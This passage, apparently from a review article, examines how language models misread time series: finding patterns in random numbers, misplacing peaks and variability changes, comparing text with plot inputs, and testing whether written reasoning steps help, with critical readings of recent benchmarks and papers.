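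Knowing that the numbers were random may also have made o3 too strict as a judge. Before the main experiment, the researchers compared its verdicts with their own on 21 descriptions and disagreed with it only once about whether a description was acceptable. o3 had rejected Gemini's explanation of 85, 1, 3, 34, 1 as 85 followed by a cycle through the first, fourth and ninth Fibonacci numbers, a far-fetched rule that nevertheless fits. With one error in 21, the true error rate could be as high as 24 percent, and the researchers had left out vague descriptions, which are probably harder to grade. They acknowledge that their success rates may not be accurate in absolute terms.

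A fairer test of what o3 could recognize would have it grade the same answers without being told where the numbers came from. *MatheMagic* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, uses a program to check whether the rule a model states reproduces the examples in the prompt. The same check would catch every rule that the numbers contradict, provided the model states it precisely enough to run, but it would miss arbitrary rules that happen to fit.

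### Newer models

No one seems to have directly repeated this experiment with models from 2026, and the five models tested are now well behind the best. The closest evidence on newer models comes from tables of data rather than short series.

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex analyze 11 data sets, each with a yes-or-no research question. They also gave it copies in which they had shuffled every column separately, which removes any relationship between the columns. The model sometimes reported a strong relationship in the shuffled copies. In some of these cases it had misinterpreted statistical significance, and in others it had tried several tests and based its answer on the lowest p-value.

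In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of searching matters. They gave eleven models, including several from Google's Gemma 4 family, data from experiments in which the treatment had no effect. Each model had ten rounds to revise its analysis after seeing the results. A correct method would report an effect in 5 percent of cases. The models' first analyses reported one in 7.5 percent of cases, and the analyses they ended up reporting did so in 11.1 percent. When the researchers locked the analysis of each batch of data before revealing its results, the rate was 6.8 percent. All these rates are far below the failure rates on random number series, but the tasks differ too much to show that the newer models are better.

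Recent models also miss real patterns. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, gave seven model configurations, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, records of rock-paper-scissors games and asked them to identify each player's strategy. Some players ignored earlier rounds, while others chose each move by a rule based on what had just happened. Every configuration except GPT-5 was significantly worse at identifying the rule-followers. Lengthening the records from 100 to 1,000 rounds didn't help and often made the results worse, although a standard statistical method identified every player correctly at every length. Making a model more reluctant to report patterns would not fix errors like these.

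### Unsupported connections in text

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) directly compares nine models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, with people. The study used three tasks, with about 100 answers from each model on each task and a similar number of human participants. The tasks use written statements and stories, not number series, so they bear on time series only by analogy.

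In the first task, participants read about good and bad deeds in two animal communities and chose which one a teammate would come from. In the larger community 18 of 26 deeds were good, and in the smaller 9 of 13, so the proportions were identical. The second task had the same design, but with good and bad news about two companies. In the third, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly two events in a story were connected, with 4 meaning "uncertain".

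| Measure | Neutral answer | People | Average of nine models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the community with fewer statements | 50% | 46% | 15% | 12% |
| Chose the company with fewer statements | 50% | 40% | 31% | 43% |
| Average rating of the connection | 4 | 4.34 | 5.37 | 6.24 |

Mai and colleagues conclude that models see illusory patterns more readily than people do. The two choice tasks may not support this, because preferring the longer record can be reasonable. Someone who starts by treating every rate of good deeds as equally likely would estimate 67.9 percent for the larger community and 66.7 percent for the smaller. The difference is tiny, but a model that has the same slight preference every time will choose the larger community in nearly all of its 100 answers, while the preferences of 100 different people vary and partly cancel out.

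A control experiment partly addresses this objection. Mai and colleagues lowered the larger community's record to 16 good deeds out of 24, so that the smaller one was better by both the raw proportion and the estimate above. GPT-5.2 still chose the smaller community only 31 percent of the time. Of the eight combinations of four models and two choice tasks, seven showed a significant preference for the option with more statements and a worse record. In this experiment, the models seem to have treated the amount of good news as a sign of quality.

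The problem with the story task is instead that 4 may not be the right answer. In one story, the families of three rival construction company owners stay at the same bed and breakfast, and then all three companies raise their prices sharply. A reader could reasonably suspect an agreement. The four models that Mai and colleagues tested further did respond to evidence. Their average ratings fell to about 2.6 when the order of events counted against a connection and rose above 6.6 when the story included direct proof. Asking models to think step by step brought their answers closer to people's in all three tasks, but differences remained.

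Mai and colleagues also examined three small open models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. They compared which features were active with the original prompts and which were active with reminders to compare proportions or consider other explanations. In the story task, the reminders increased activity in features associated with analysis and reduced it in features associated with details of the story. They then adjusted the ten features that had changed most. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this increased how often the model chose the smaller community from 17 to 35 percent and lowered the story rating from 5.94 to 4.48.

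But adjusting ten randomly chosen features raised the first figure to 29 percent and lowered the second to 5.31. About two-thirds of the change in the community task, and over 40 percent of the change in the story task, therefore didn't depend on which features were chosen. The experiment shows that internal adjustments can weaken the tendency, but it is weaker evidence about the cause.

### People and random sequences

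The human tendency to see patterns in random events is well known. *Regular and random judgements are not two sides of the same coin* (Gronchi and Sloman, 2021) mentions Londoners who believed that bombs fell in clusters during the Second World War, and iPod users who doubted that the shuffle function was random.

The most famous example is the "hot hand", the belief that a basketball player who has just scored is more likely to score again. In 1985, Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky found no such effect in shooting records and argued that the hot hand was an illusion. *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2018) proved that a common way of measuring the effect is biased in short sequences.

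Three tosses of a fair coin are enough to show the bias. Six of the eight possible sequences have a head in the first two tosses, and for each of these we can work out what share of the tosses right after a head are also heads:

HHH 100%, HHT 50%, HTH 0%, HTT 0%, THH 100%, THT 0%

The average is 42 percent, not 50. A player who scores equally often after hits and after misses in a short record is therefore doing better after hits than chance would predict. The researchers in the 1985 study used the wrong baseline for chance, so they called a real pattern false. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected the baseline, the study's conclusion reversed.

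Other parts of the 1985 study have held up better. *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, accepts that fans greatly overestimate the effect and that people see hot hands even in random sequences. *A Re-Examination of "Bias" in Human Randomness Perception* (Warren, Gostoli and colleagues, 2017) examined whether such errors are irrational by testing the idea that they reflect the sequences people actually experience, given the limits of memory and attention.

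When people are asked to make up coin tosses, they switch between heads and tails about 60 percent of the time, while a fair coin switches half the time. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, found that most of the language models they tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, also switched too often. These models averaged around five switches in eight tosses, compared with 3.5 for a fair coin. A model that switches too often might also report an ordinary streak as a pattern, though producing random sequences and recognizing them are different tasks.

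*Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events* describes how people who have seen identical outcomes can make opposite predictions if they believe that different processes produced them. Someone might expect a basketball player's run of successes to continue but a roulette wheel's to end. The difference can be reasonable when the processes do behave differently. Ishikawa and colleagues gave their models five numbers without saying where they came from, whereas a user who asks about a share price or a heart rate usually says what the numbers measure.

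## Misread values, peaks and changes in variability

A model misreads a series when it reports a real feature but gets its place, size or direction wrong, as with the misplaced peak in the server log. Finding a rule in random numbers is a different error, because the rule doesn't exist. A misread change in variability is harder to catch than a misplaced peak because no single entry shows it.

### How one misplaced trough reverses an answer

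Suppose a service handles these numbers of requests per second over 16 minutes:

52, 51, 53, 52, 50, 52, 51, 47, 38, 31, 36, 44, 49, 51, 52, 51

Engineers installed an update in minute 11. Their rule is to undo an update if the service reached its lowest point afterwards, and to keep it otherwise. A model writes:

"The service normally handles 50 to 53 requests per second. It fell to a low of 31 in minute 13 and then recovered. The low came after the update, so I recommend undoing the update."

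The low of 31 came in minute 10, before the update, so under the rule the update should stay. The model gets right the normal range, the size of the trough and the recovery, and its conclusion follows from its premises. Its only error is when the trough occurred. If the update ended the problem, undoing it could bring the problem back.

The same mistake can also be harmless. If the model had put the trough in minute 7, it would again have been three minutes off but would have given the right answer. Reporting the low as 33 wouldn't have changed the answer either. A test that grades only final answers will therefore miss some misreadings.

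### Why models lose their place

To find a trough in a string of digits, a model has to assemble each number from its tokens, compare it with the others, and work out the position of the smallest. Researchers have tested some of the ways this can go wrong, but other suggested failures are still conjecture.

**Split numbers.** *Can LLMs Understand Time Series Anomalies?* (Zhou and Yu, 2025) tested whether Gruver and colleagues' remedy, a space between digits, helps models find abnormal stretches in synthetic series. It scored four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 0 to 100, with partial credit for near misses. The spaces helped only GPT-4o-mini, and only with abnormal trends, where its score rose from 12 to 26. Its score fell by almost half with two other kinds of anomaly.

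Even that one gain is doubtful. Of the 400 trend series, 230 had no anomaly, and a model earned full marks on those by answering "none". With the spaces, GPT-4o-mini's precision and recall (without credit for near misses) were both exactly 22.75 percent, or 91 of the 400 series. It would have scored the same by correctly answering "none" 91 times and never finding an anomaly.

Zhou and Yu also tested whether poor arithmetic was the cause. They taught the models to add without carrying, which cut Gemini's accuracy on five-digit sums from 100 to 12 percent, but the models' ability to find anomalies hardly changed. These experiments don't rule out tokenization as a cause of misread values, but they give little reason to think it is the main one.

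**Counting positions.** The values in a list aren't numbered, so a model has to count them. The evidence for this cause is much stronger. In one test in *LLaTiSA*, models had to give the value and position of the highest and lowest points in synthetic series of 64 to 512 values. GPT-4o got both points right in 6 percent of cases. When the researchers printed each value's position beside it, the figure rose to 23 percent. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, improved from 33 to 60 percent.

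Printed positions still helped after training. The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same tasks, one with printed positions and one without, and tested both on real data. The copy with positions located both extremes in 88 percent of cases, and the other in 65 percent. Counting is clearly part of the problem, but GPT-4o's 23 percent shows that there are other causes.

Longer series require a model to compare more values. When Zhou and Yu shortened series from 1,000 values to 300, scores usually rose, even though the shorter versions contained less information. Gemini's score for finding changes in frequency rose from 34 to 54, but GPT-4o-mini's score for finding abnormal trends did not improve. Shortening a series also makes its values easier to count, so this experiment can't show whether the models were failing at comparing or at counting.

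Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peak-Detector*, suggest that language models also misplace heartbeats because they write one token at a time, so small errors can accumulate over a long answer. They base this on earlier research, and it remains a conjecture for peaks. Some models also get stuck before they reach an answer. In the *LLaTiSA* tests on real data, Qwen3-8B gave a valid answer only 68 percent of the time without printed positions, and text-based models often fell into repetitive loops. *KairosVL* (2026) describes commercial models that copied out large parts of the data while reasoning, sometimes until they ran out of space.

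A model that reads a plot doesn't have to count values, but it can miss small differences. In *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026), raising the plot resolution from 25 to 100 dots per inch increased GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about heart rhythms from 31 to 44 percent, and that of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, from 39 to 44 percent.

The evidence on numerical encoders is only suggestive. *LLaTiSA* found that ChatTS often got a value roughly right but its position wrong. ChatTS located both extremes in 37 percent of synthetic series, which came from the same generator as its training data, and in 8 percent of real ones. It compresses each patch into one vector, which could blur positions within the patch. Testing this would require varying the patch length while keeping everything else the same.

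### Explaining 500 synthetic series

Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *TSQueryBench*, asked six models to explain features that the researchers had built into 500 synthetic series. There were 50 series for each of ten question types, with lengths from 100 to 500 values. One annotator checked every number in the answers against the data and marked each answer wrong, partly correct or fully correct. This table gives the percentage that were fully correct for five of the types and overall:

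| Question | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | DeepSeek v3.2 | Claude 3 Haiku | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single spike | 70 | 46 | 94 | 68 | 98 | 94 |
| A drop in a seasonal series | 6 | 0 | 8 | 24 | 12 | 16 |
| The largest of several spikes | 12 | 8 | 10 | 32 | 60 | 2 |
| A change in the average | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 88 |
| A change in volatility | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
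| All ten types | 18 | 13 | 30 | 31 | 36 | 38 |

Most models did well when one value stood out from the values around it, but much worse when they had to compare several candidates. Qwen explained 94 percent of the single spikes correctly but identified the largest of several spikes only 2 percent of the time. A drop in a seasonal series is hard for a similar reason. The value may be normal for the series as a whole and low only for that point in the cycle, so the model has to compare it with the same point in other cycles.

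Some of the failures may come from the grading. On changes in the average, Qwen scored 88 percent and no other model scored above 8 percent. Sivalingam and colleagues attribute such gaps largely to format, because answers whose layout matched the marking criteria scored higher. A model could therefore have read the series correctly and still lost the mark. The table also counts partly correct answers as failures, and these made up between 22 and 34 percent of each model's answers.

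The volatility questions show both problems. In one series of 100 values, the standard deviation fell from about 7.2 to 3.3 at position 45. Qwen correctly wrote that the swings became smaller, but it put the change at position 34. The annotator marked the answer wrong, partly because it gave no standard deviations. That objection seems harsh, because the question asked only for a comparison of "the variability before and after".

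Misplacing the change is a more serious error, though some imprecision is unavoidable because a volatile period can by chance end with a few small swings that look like the start of the calm period. Qwen assigned ten readings from the volatile period to the calm one. If the readings follow a normal distribution around a known mean, ten such readings would fit the calm period's spread better than the volatile period's only about 6 percent of the time. A standard statistical method would therefore usually have come closer.

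With only one annotator, we can't tell how much the near-zero scores on volatility depend on that person's standards. Also, none of the models was among the strongest available in 2026. Four have between 8 and 31 billion parameters, and Claude 3 Haiku dates from 2024. The same models were better at picking out a correct explanation than at writing one, so a poor explanation doesn't prove that a model can't extract the relevant information.

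### Reporting too many anomalies

Sivalingam and colleagues also gave the models 100 series with one to ten anomalies each, and asked how many anomalies there were and the position and size of each. Gemma 4 gave the right number of anomalies in 45 percent of series, DeepSeek in 25 percent and Qwen in 12 percent. The other three models almost never did.

The models were better at finding anomalies than at counting them. The researchers counted a reported position as correct if it was within two steps of the true one. Gemma 4 and DeepSeek both had F1 scores of about 0.87 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of reported anomalies that are real with the share of real anomalies that the model reports. The models tended to report too many anomalies. In one series with nine anomalies, for example, Qwen found all nine but added two more, at positions 4 and 6, where the values had changed only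 slightly.

Extra anomalies can be classed as either misreadings or false patterns. The values at positions 4 and 6 were real, but the model wrongly called them abnormal. However, the question didn't define an anomaly, so the model had to choose its own threshold. Stating a threshold in the question would show how many of the extra reports come from misreading the series.

Gemma 4's F1 score fell from 0.99 on series of 100 values to 0.63 on series of 500. Three other models also did worse on the longer series, while Qwen and Claude 3 Haiku did slightly better.

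### Errors on real software incidents

Synthetic series are cleaner than most real data. *ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) contains 750 multiple-choice questions about 142 series from 63 incidents at Datadog, which sells monitoring software. The questions cover, for example, when an anomaly began or whether it came before an anomaly in another series. Some of the series contain hundreds of separate lines.

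The researchers sampled 50 wrong answers from all the models they tested and read the reasoning behind them. They classed 48 percent as errors of perception, including invented values or time ranges and anomalies placed at the wrong time. Another 42 percent came from neglecting available information, such as some of the lines in a plot or what the series measured, and 10 percent from not following instructions. With only 50 errors, the true share of perception errors could plausibly be from 34 to 62 percent. The sample also mixes strong and weak models, so we can't infer from it how often the best ones misread a series.

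A model trained by the researchers described 25 lines showing delays in a messaging system as steady, although one had begun a large climb at 07:20. In another case, OpenAI's GPT-5 described a line as flat at 1.0 and concluded that it contained no anomaly. The line was flat, but a system failure had left gaps in it that coincided exactly with a drop in the second series. This error could fit either of the two largest categories, since GPT-5 overlooked the gaps and did not consider what missing data would mean in that system.

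The analysis covers only wrong answers, so it leaves out misreadings behind correct answers. In one example from Xie, Cohen and colleagues, another of their models correctly answered that two anomalies were unrelated but invented some details in its explanation.

The best scores as of April 2026 were close together. The researchers' own model, which combines a forecasting model with a vision-language model, answered 63.9 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 62.7 percent for GPT-5, 61.3 for GPT-5.4, 58.1 for Gemini 3 Pro and 54.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Stronger models have appeared since. Always choosing the most common answer to each kind of question would score 45.1 percent, and two Datadog experts averaged 72.7 percent on a quarter of the questions. On questions about when an anomaly began, GPT-5.4 scored 64 percent and GPT-5 scored 45, so newer models may already be better at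 locating events even where their overall scores are similar.

### Text or plots

If counting and long inputs cause many misreadings, a plot should help, and in most comparisons it does. In the table below, the Zhou and Yu rows use their score, which gives credit for near misses, and the other rows give the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Model | Digits | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy stretches in a regular wave (Zhou and Yu) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41 | 94 |
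| Changes in a wave's frequency (Zhou and Yu) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 54 | 14 |
| Local patterns (*LLaTiSA*) | GPT-4o | 48 | 72 |
| Heart rhythms (*TimeSeriesExamAgent*) | GPT-4o | 40 | 42 |
| Heart rhythms (*TimeSeriesExamAgent*) | Gemma 3 27B | 42 | 50 |
| Software incidents (*ARFBench*) | GPT-5 | 56 | 63 |

Zhou and Yu conclude that models detect anomalies better in images than in text, except for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini on changes in frequency. But some of this advantage may come from models reporting no anomaly in a plot. GPT-4o-mini scored 57.5 on plots of trends, where exactly 57.5 percent of the series had no anomaly, and its basic score on plots of frequency changes was 10.0, where exactly 10 percent had none. It could have earned both scores by answering "none" every time. Gemini scored only slightly higher on plots of trends, at 60. Its result on noisy stretches is much stronger evidence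 of an advantage, since only 29 percent of those series had no anomaly.

The comparison of plots with text in *ARFBench* isn't entirely fair to text, because the researchers had to cut some of the long series to fit the model's input limit. Plots helped GPT-5 most on questions about timing. It correctly identified the end of an anomaly in 69 percent of cases with plots and 39 percent with text. Text was better for identifying which of several lines was abnormal, with 47 percent correct against 32 percent for plots. Plots also use far fewer tokens for long series. *KairosVL* reports that a large, detailed image takes around 1,500 tokens, and that commercial models were more accurate with images than with text in every scenario tested.

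A study of newer models found the reverse. Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic evaluation of vision-language models for observational astronomical reasoning tasks*, asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 to assign each of 142 simulated light curves, which record an astronomical object's brightness over time, to one of five types of object. All three did better with a table of numbers than with a plot of the same measurements, by up to 23 percentage points.

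The newer models may be better at reading numbers, but the form of the data could also explain the result. The table gave the time of each measurement, so the models didn't have to count positions as they would in a list without times. Light curves can also have few measurements and irregular gaps, which makes their shape harder to see in a plot. Testing the same models on the same curves with the times removed would help to separate these explanations.

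The choice of input also depends on the question. *LLaTiSA* compared models of the same size that had the same training but different forms of input. On local patterns, the model with plots scored 68 percent and the one with numbered text 39 percent. On exact highs and lows, numbered text reached 88 percent, and the paper didn't test plots alone because it considered them too imprecise. A model trained on both a plot and a picture of a numbered table scored 76 percent on local patterns and 87 percent on highs and lows. GPT-4o, which didn't have that training, located both extremes in only 2 percent of cases with the picture of the table, but in 54 percent with a plot and the numbered values as text.

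## How writing out the steps changes the answer

A model can misread a time series with or without writing out its steps. If it writes them out, any misreading becomes part of the text it uses to work out the rest of its answer. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lapras* that written steps can make answers about time series worse, although developers usually expect them to help, as they often do in mathematics.

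### The verbalization bottleneck

Chen and colleagues argue that models with a numerical encoder, which receive a series as vectors, face a "verbalization bottleneck". To reason in words, such a model first has to describe the series, a step it can skip when it answers directly. A few sentences can't hold everything in the vectors, so the description may leave out or distort something important. Later steps rely mainly on the description, so the model is unlikely to detect the mistake and carries it through to the answer.

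In one example, a city's grid operator has to decide whether temperature data show a long spell of extreme cold that would justify starting emergency generators. The values swing between about −10 and 40 throughout, so the correct answer is to keep standard capacity. A model trained to write out its steps described a "distinct and sustained upward trend" that peaked near position 120 and stayed high until about position 220. It concluded that the grid was under severe stress and chose the generators.

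Both the description and the inference are wrong. A sustained rise in temperature would be evidence against extreme cold, but the model concluded the opposite because it treated the temperatures as if they measured energy demand. The example therefore doesn't show that the description alone caused the wrong conclusion.

### Cutting the reasoning off sentence by sentence

To find out where the errors enter, Chen and colleagues tested SLIP-1B, a one-billion-parameter model for sensor data that they had trained to write rationales. For each test question, they had the model's own rationale and a reference rationale. They gave the model only the first sentence of a rationale and asked for an answer, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. Other researchers use this procedure to test whether an answer depends on the rationale at all. Chen and colleagues also labeled each sentence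 as describing the series or reasoning from the description. If poor descriptions cause the errors, the reference rationale should lead to more accurate answers than the model's own by the end of the descriptive sentences, and the model's later reasoning should not close the gap.

On TSR, a set of questions like the one about the generators, accuracy by the end of the description was 0.22 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) with the reference than with the model's own text. On a test of identifying sleep stages, the gap was 0.17. Both gaps persisted to the end of the rationale.

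However, the reference rationales may have had an unfair advantage. Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model, wrote them for both tests, and its prompt included the correct answer as well as plots and summary statistics, so it could pick out the features that point to that answer. The reference for the generator question states that there is no "sustained spike above the baseline", which nearly rules out the emergency option. Some of the gap may therefore come from such hints at the answer rather than from flaws in SLIP-1B's descriptions of the series.

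One could test whether the reference descriptions hint at the answer by replacing each with a description of a different series that has the same correct answer. If accuracy stayed high, the model would be relying on the hint rather than on facts about the series. Descriptions written without access to the answer would make an even fairer comparison.

The evidence that later steps neglect the series is weaker. On a single question, Chen and colleagues measured ChatTS-7B's attention, the weight that the model gives to each earlier token as it writes the next one. In a middle layer, the series received 4.7 percent of the attention when the model wrote out its steps and 11.2 percent when it answered directly. In the first layer the shares were nearly equal, and in the last both were below 1 percent. Some decline is expected because a rationale adds many tokens that also receive attention, and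 a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean that the series has less influence on the answer.

They also tracked the probability that SLIP-1B gave to each possible answer as its rationale grew, using one example per task. The model tended to put nearly all the probability on one answer after the first sentence and keep it there. This fits equally well with an early mistake being hard to undo and with the model settling on an answer almost at once, then writing sentences to match. In the second case, the later reasoning doesn't carry an error forward, because it has no effect on the answer.

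### Direct answers compared with written steps

The practical question is whether a model does better with its own rationale or with none. Chen and colleagues trained four models in both ways, once on answers alone and once on rationales followed by answers, with the same learning rate and the same number of passes through the data. Average accuracy fell from 66.65 to 61.76 percent for ChatTS-7B but rose from 56.35 to 57.31 percent for OpenTSLM-1B. This table gives the change in percentage points for each task:

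| Task | ChatTS-7B | OpenTSLM-1B | SLIP-1B | ITFormer-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart diagnosis (yes or no) | −22.4 | −5.6 | +0.6 | −1.9 |
| Sleep stages | −8.0 | −4.8 | −7.0 | −9.3 |
| Physical activity | +3.4 | −3.7 | −3.3 | −2.8 |
| Real-world decisions (TSR) | −4.6 | +19.4 | +11.3 | 0.0 |
| Aircraft engine faults | +7.3 | −0.5 | −3.6 | +0.5 |
| Average | −4.9 | +1.0 | −0.4 | −2.7 |

Heart diagnosis accounts for most of ChatTS-7B's average decline. Over the other four tasks, its accuracy fell by only half a point on average. OpenTSLM-1B's small average gain comes entirely from TSR, and it did worse on every other task. The engine test has just 193 questions, so ChatTS-7B's gain of 7.3 points there amounts to 14 questions and could be chance.

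The evidence of harm is most consistent on sleep stages, where all four models lost between 4.8 and 9.3 points. The heart results are harder to interpret. For this task, a template turned existing annotations into rationales with steps for choosing a diagnostic criterion, identifying the relevant findings, locating them in the recording and giving a diagnosis. Each step is another chance for error, which could explain why ChatTS-7B fell from 82 to 59 percent, but SLIP-1B learned from the same rationales and its score did not fall.

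The TSR results count against using the truncation experiment to explain why written steps hurt. SLIP-1B showed its largest gap on TSR, 0.22, so its rationales were much worse than the reference, yet writing them out still raised its accuracy from 50.9 to 62.2 percent.

The models' low starting scores may help explain this gain. Each TSR question comes with two series that have different correct answers. A model that ignored the series would give the same answer both times, so it could get at most half of the questions right if the test includes both versions. When answering directly, SLIP-1B scored barely above that limit, and OpenTSLM-1B scored well below it, at 33.3 percent. Direct training seems to have taught these models little about using the series on this task, and training on rationales may have taught them more.

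Chen and colleagues' own method replaces the written steps with internal vectors. It had higher average accuracy than written steps with all four models, but it also changes the training in other ways.

### Rationales from a model that knew the answer

Training on rationales can also go wrong when the model writing them already has the answer. This was true of the rationales GPT-4o wrote for OpenTSLM and those Qwen3.5-27B wrote for Chen and colleagues. A model told that a recording shows deep sleep can list the textbook signs of deep sleep whether or not it can detect them in the plot. Chen and colleagues checked the rationales for correctness and for following the template, but a rationale can reach the right answer without describing the series well.

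The model that learns from these rationales doesn't have the answer. Using the notation from earlier, with X for the series, R for the rationale and y for the answer, it learns to write each rationale with probability:

p(R | X) = Σ p(y | X) · p(R | X, y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The last factor is how the writer behaved when it knew y. If that answer largely determined what the writer said, the student can only imitate it by first guessing the answer from the series and then writing the matching story. What looks like a description is then a guess in disguise. This would also make a gap open during the description in the truncation experiment, even if the model hadn't misread any feature of the series.

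Guessing this way can be less accurate than answering directly. Suppose a model assigns a recording a 60 percent probability of deep sleep and 40 percent of light sleep. If it answers directly, its answer is deep sleep. But if rationales for deep sleep open in three equally common ways, while those for light sleep always open in the same way, each deep-sleep opening has a probability of 20 percent and the light-sleep opening has 40 percent. A model that always writes the most likely next words, as in Chen and colleagues' tests, will start with the light-sleep opening and then has to continue with a rationale for light sleep. How often this happens in practice is unknown.

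Rationales also make up most of the training signal. If a rationale has 140 tokens and the answer has one, only one of the 141 predictions counted in the training loss is the answer. Gui, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *BrainCoT* that this encourages superficial imitation of the reasoning. When training their model of brain signals, they give the rationale less weight whenever the model's answer is poor.

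Their rationales also come from a different source, software that measures properties of each recording, such as the relative strength of different brain-wave frequencies, and uses a template to state whether the chosen ones are high or low. The software favors properties that help predict the correct answers across a whole data set, but its description of any one recording depends only on the signal. Gui and colleagues report that the model is more accurate when it reasons first, but the version that reasons also had an additional stage of training, so the improvement may not be due to the reasoning.

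The same problem arises in forecasting when the writer of a rationale already knows the outcome. For *TimeOmni-o1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write rationales for 5,067 forecasts. The model could see the values to be predicted but was told not to quote them or hedge with words such as "plausible". In one sample, Dorchester Minerals announces its quarterly cash distribution. Claude argues that this is good news for investors, so the price should rise from its steady level to around or above its previous highs. The price did rise, but investors often expect such payments, and someone who couldn't see the later prices would have had little reason to be so sure.

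Two doctoral students checked a sample of these rationales for contradictions and factual errors and passed 97.7 percent of them. But a rationale written with hindsight can be free of both. A model trained on thousands of such rationales could learn to sound certain about links between events and prices that no one could have predicted.

### Evidence that written steps help

Even so, TimeOmni-o1 did better with these rationales than without them. It combines Chronos-2, a model trained to forecast numbers, with Qwen3.5-9B, a language model that writes the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues trained a second version by the same recipe but without rationales. The version that reasons scored higher in nine of 12 subject areas when answering questions, and its forecasts had about 6 percent less error. (The error measure also penalizes forecasts that are too confident or too vague.)

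One question was how many sharp drops in a 256-day record of soil nutrients could harm plants. The correct answer is three. TimeOmni-o1 listed three drops with their dates and ruled out some smaller ones, while the version without reasoning answered two. TimeOmni-o1's written steps put each drop at about 7 to 8 units, when the true sizes were 5.2, 5.6 and 8.8. But the next largest drop was only 1.3, so these errors couldn't change the count.

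The reasoning also seems to have made the model less likely to call a series abnormal. Of 453 series, 188 were normal. TimeOmni-o1 labeled 177 as normal, while the other version labeled 132 as normal. TimeOmni-o1 reported gradual drift 62 times and the other version 96 times, when the true number was 58. These totals don't show how many series each version classified correctly.

In forecasting, the reasoning helped to turn descriptions of events into numbers. Solar output in one German grid area had peaked at around 2,500 to 2,700 megawatts on three successive days, and the weather forecast for the next day mentioned clouds and light rain. TimeOmni-o1 predicted a peak of 1,144 megawatts, and the version without reasoning predicted 820. The actual peak was 1,090. In a Bitcoin example, after mixed news, TimeOmni-o1 predicted a rise to 8,448 dollars and the version without reasoning predicted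 7,744. The price ended at 8,670. This example is less convincing because the headlines appear to be from the spring of 2020, so the language model's training data may have included the later prices.

The version without reasoning did better on telecommunications, urban data and animal sounds. Zhang and colleagues explain that these questions need only a single judgment, so intermediate steps add nothing.

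Matching a time series to a list of events takes more than one judgment. *Inferring Events from Time Series using Language Models* (Tan, Merrill and colleagues, 2025) tests models on this task with series that track one team's estimated probability of winning a basketball or American football game. The model has to decide which of four lists of plays produced the series. Asking models to reason step by step raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 percent for basketball and 9.6 percent for football. The prompt also told them to compare each change with each play, ignore tiny changes and remember that substitutions don't affect the odds, and this advice may explain some of the gain.

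Models trained to reason did better still. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 got 68 percent of the basketball questions right and 43 percent of the football ones, compared with 44.5 and 33 percent for an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size. OpenAI's o1, then among the strongest reasoning models, scored 83 and 75.5 percent.

Tan and colleagues then used the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to teach a much smaller one. Unlike the writers of the sleep-stage rationales, this teacher solved each question without seeing the answer, and the researchers kept only the successful attempts. After training on about 3,200 of them, the small model's score on basketball questions rose from 11 to 111 out of 200. Much of the improvement was in format, since 162 of its original answers were unusable. The share of usable answers that were correct rose from 29 percent,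 close to chance, to 58 percent. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the score to 151. No copy of the small model was trained on answers alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the written steps.

In the anomaly tests described earlier, by contrast, Zhou and Yu found that asking models to reason explicitly did not improve their performance. Tan and colleagues gave their models about a dozen numbered win probabilities, whereas Zhou and Yu's series were far longer and did not have numbered values. Written steps may help only once a model can reliably read the values it reasons about.

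### DeepSeek-R1 as a forecaster

Wang, Cheng and Liu (2025), in *Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?*, tested a forecasting method they call TimeReasoner, which uses DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before answering. The model received the past values as digits, with a timestamp for each and a description of the data, and had no special training. It had a lower squared error than all nine rival methods on five of ten data sets and tied for the lowest on a sixth. On medical signals recorded during surgery, its error was 57 percent higher than the best rival's.

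These results show that a model that reasons in words can forecast well, but they don't show that the reasoning is the cause. Most of the rivals are neural networks trained for forecasting, so DeepSeek-R1 differs from them in much more than its written steps. The closest comparison is with Gruver and colleagues' method, in which a language model continues the digits. That method had a larger error than DeepSeek-R1 on all ten data sets, but it works from the numbers alone, while DeepSeek-R1 also had a description and timestamps. Without the description, DeepSeek-R1's error on wind data rose from 1,557 to 2,240, worse than eight of the nine rivals, and without timestamps it rose to 3,278.

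A proper test would have the same model forecast from the same information with and without reasoning. TimeOmni-o1's comparison comes much closer to this, and it showed a modest gain of 6 percent.

### Longer rationales

Longer reasoning might improve forecasts. Wang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 three times on each series and compared the lengths of its rationales with the errors of its forecasts. The forecast with the longest rationale more often had the smallest error.

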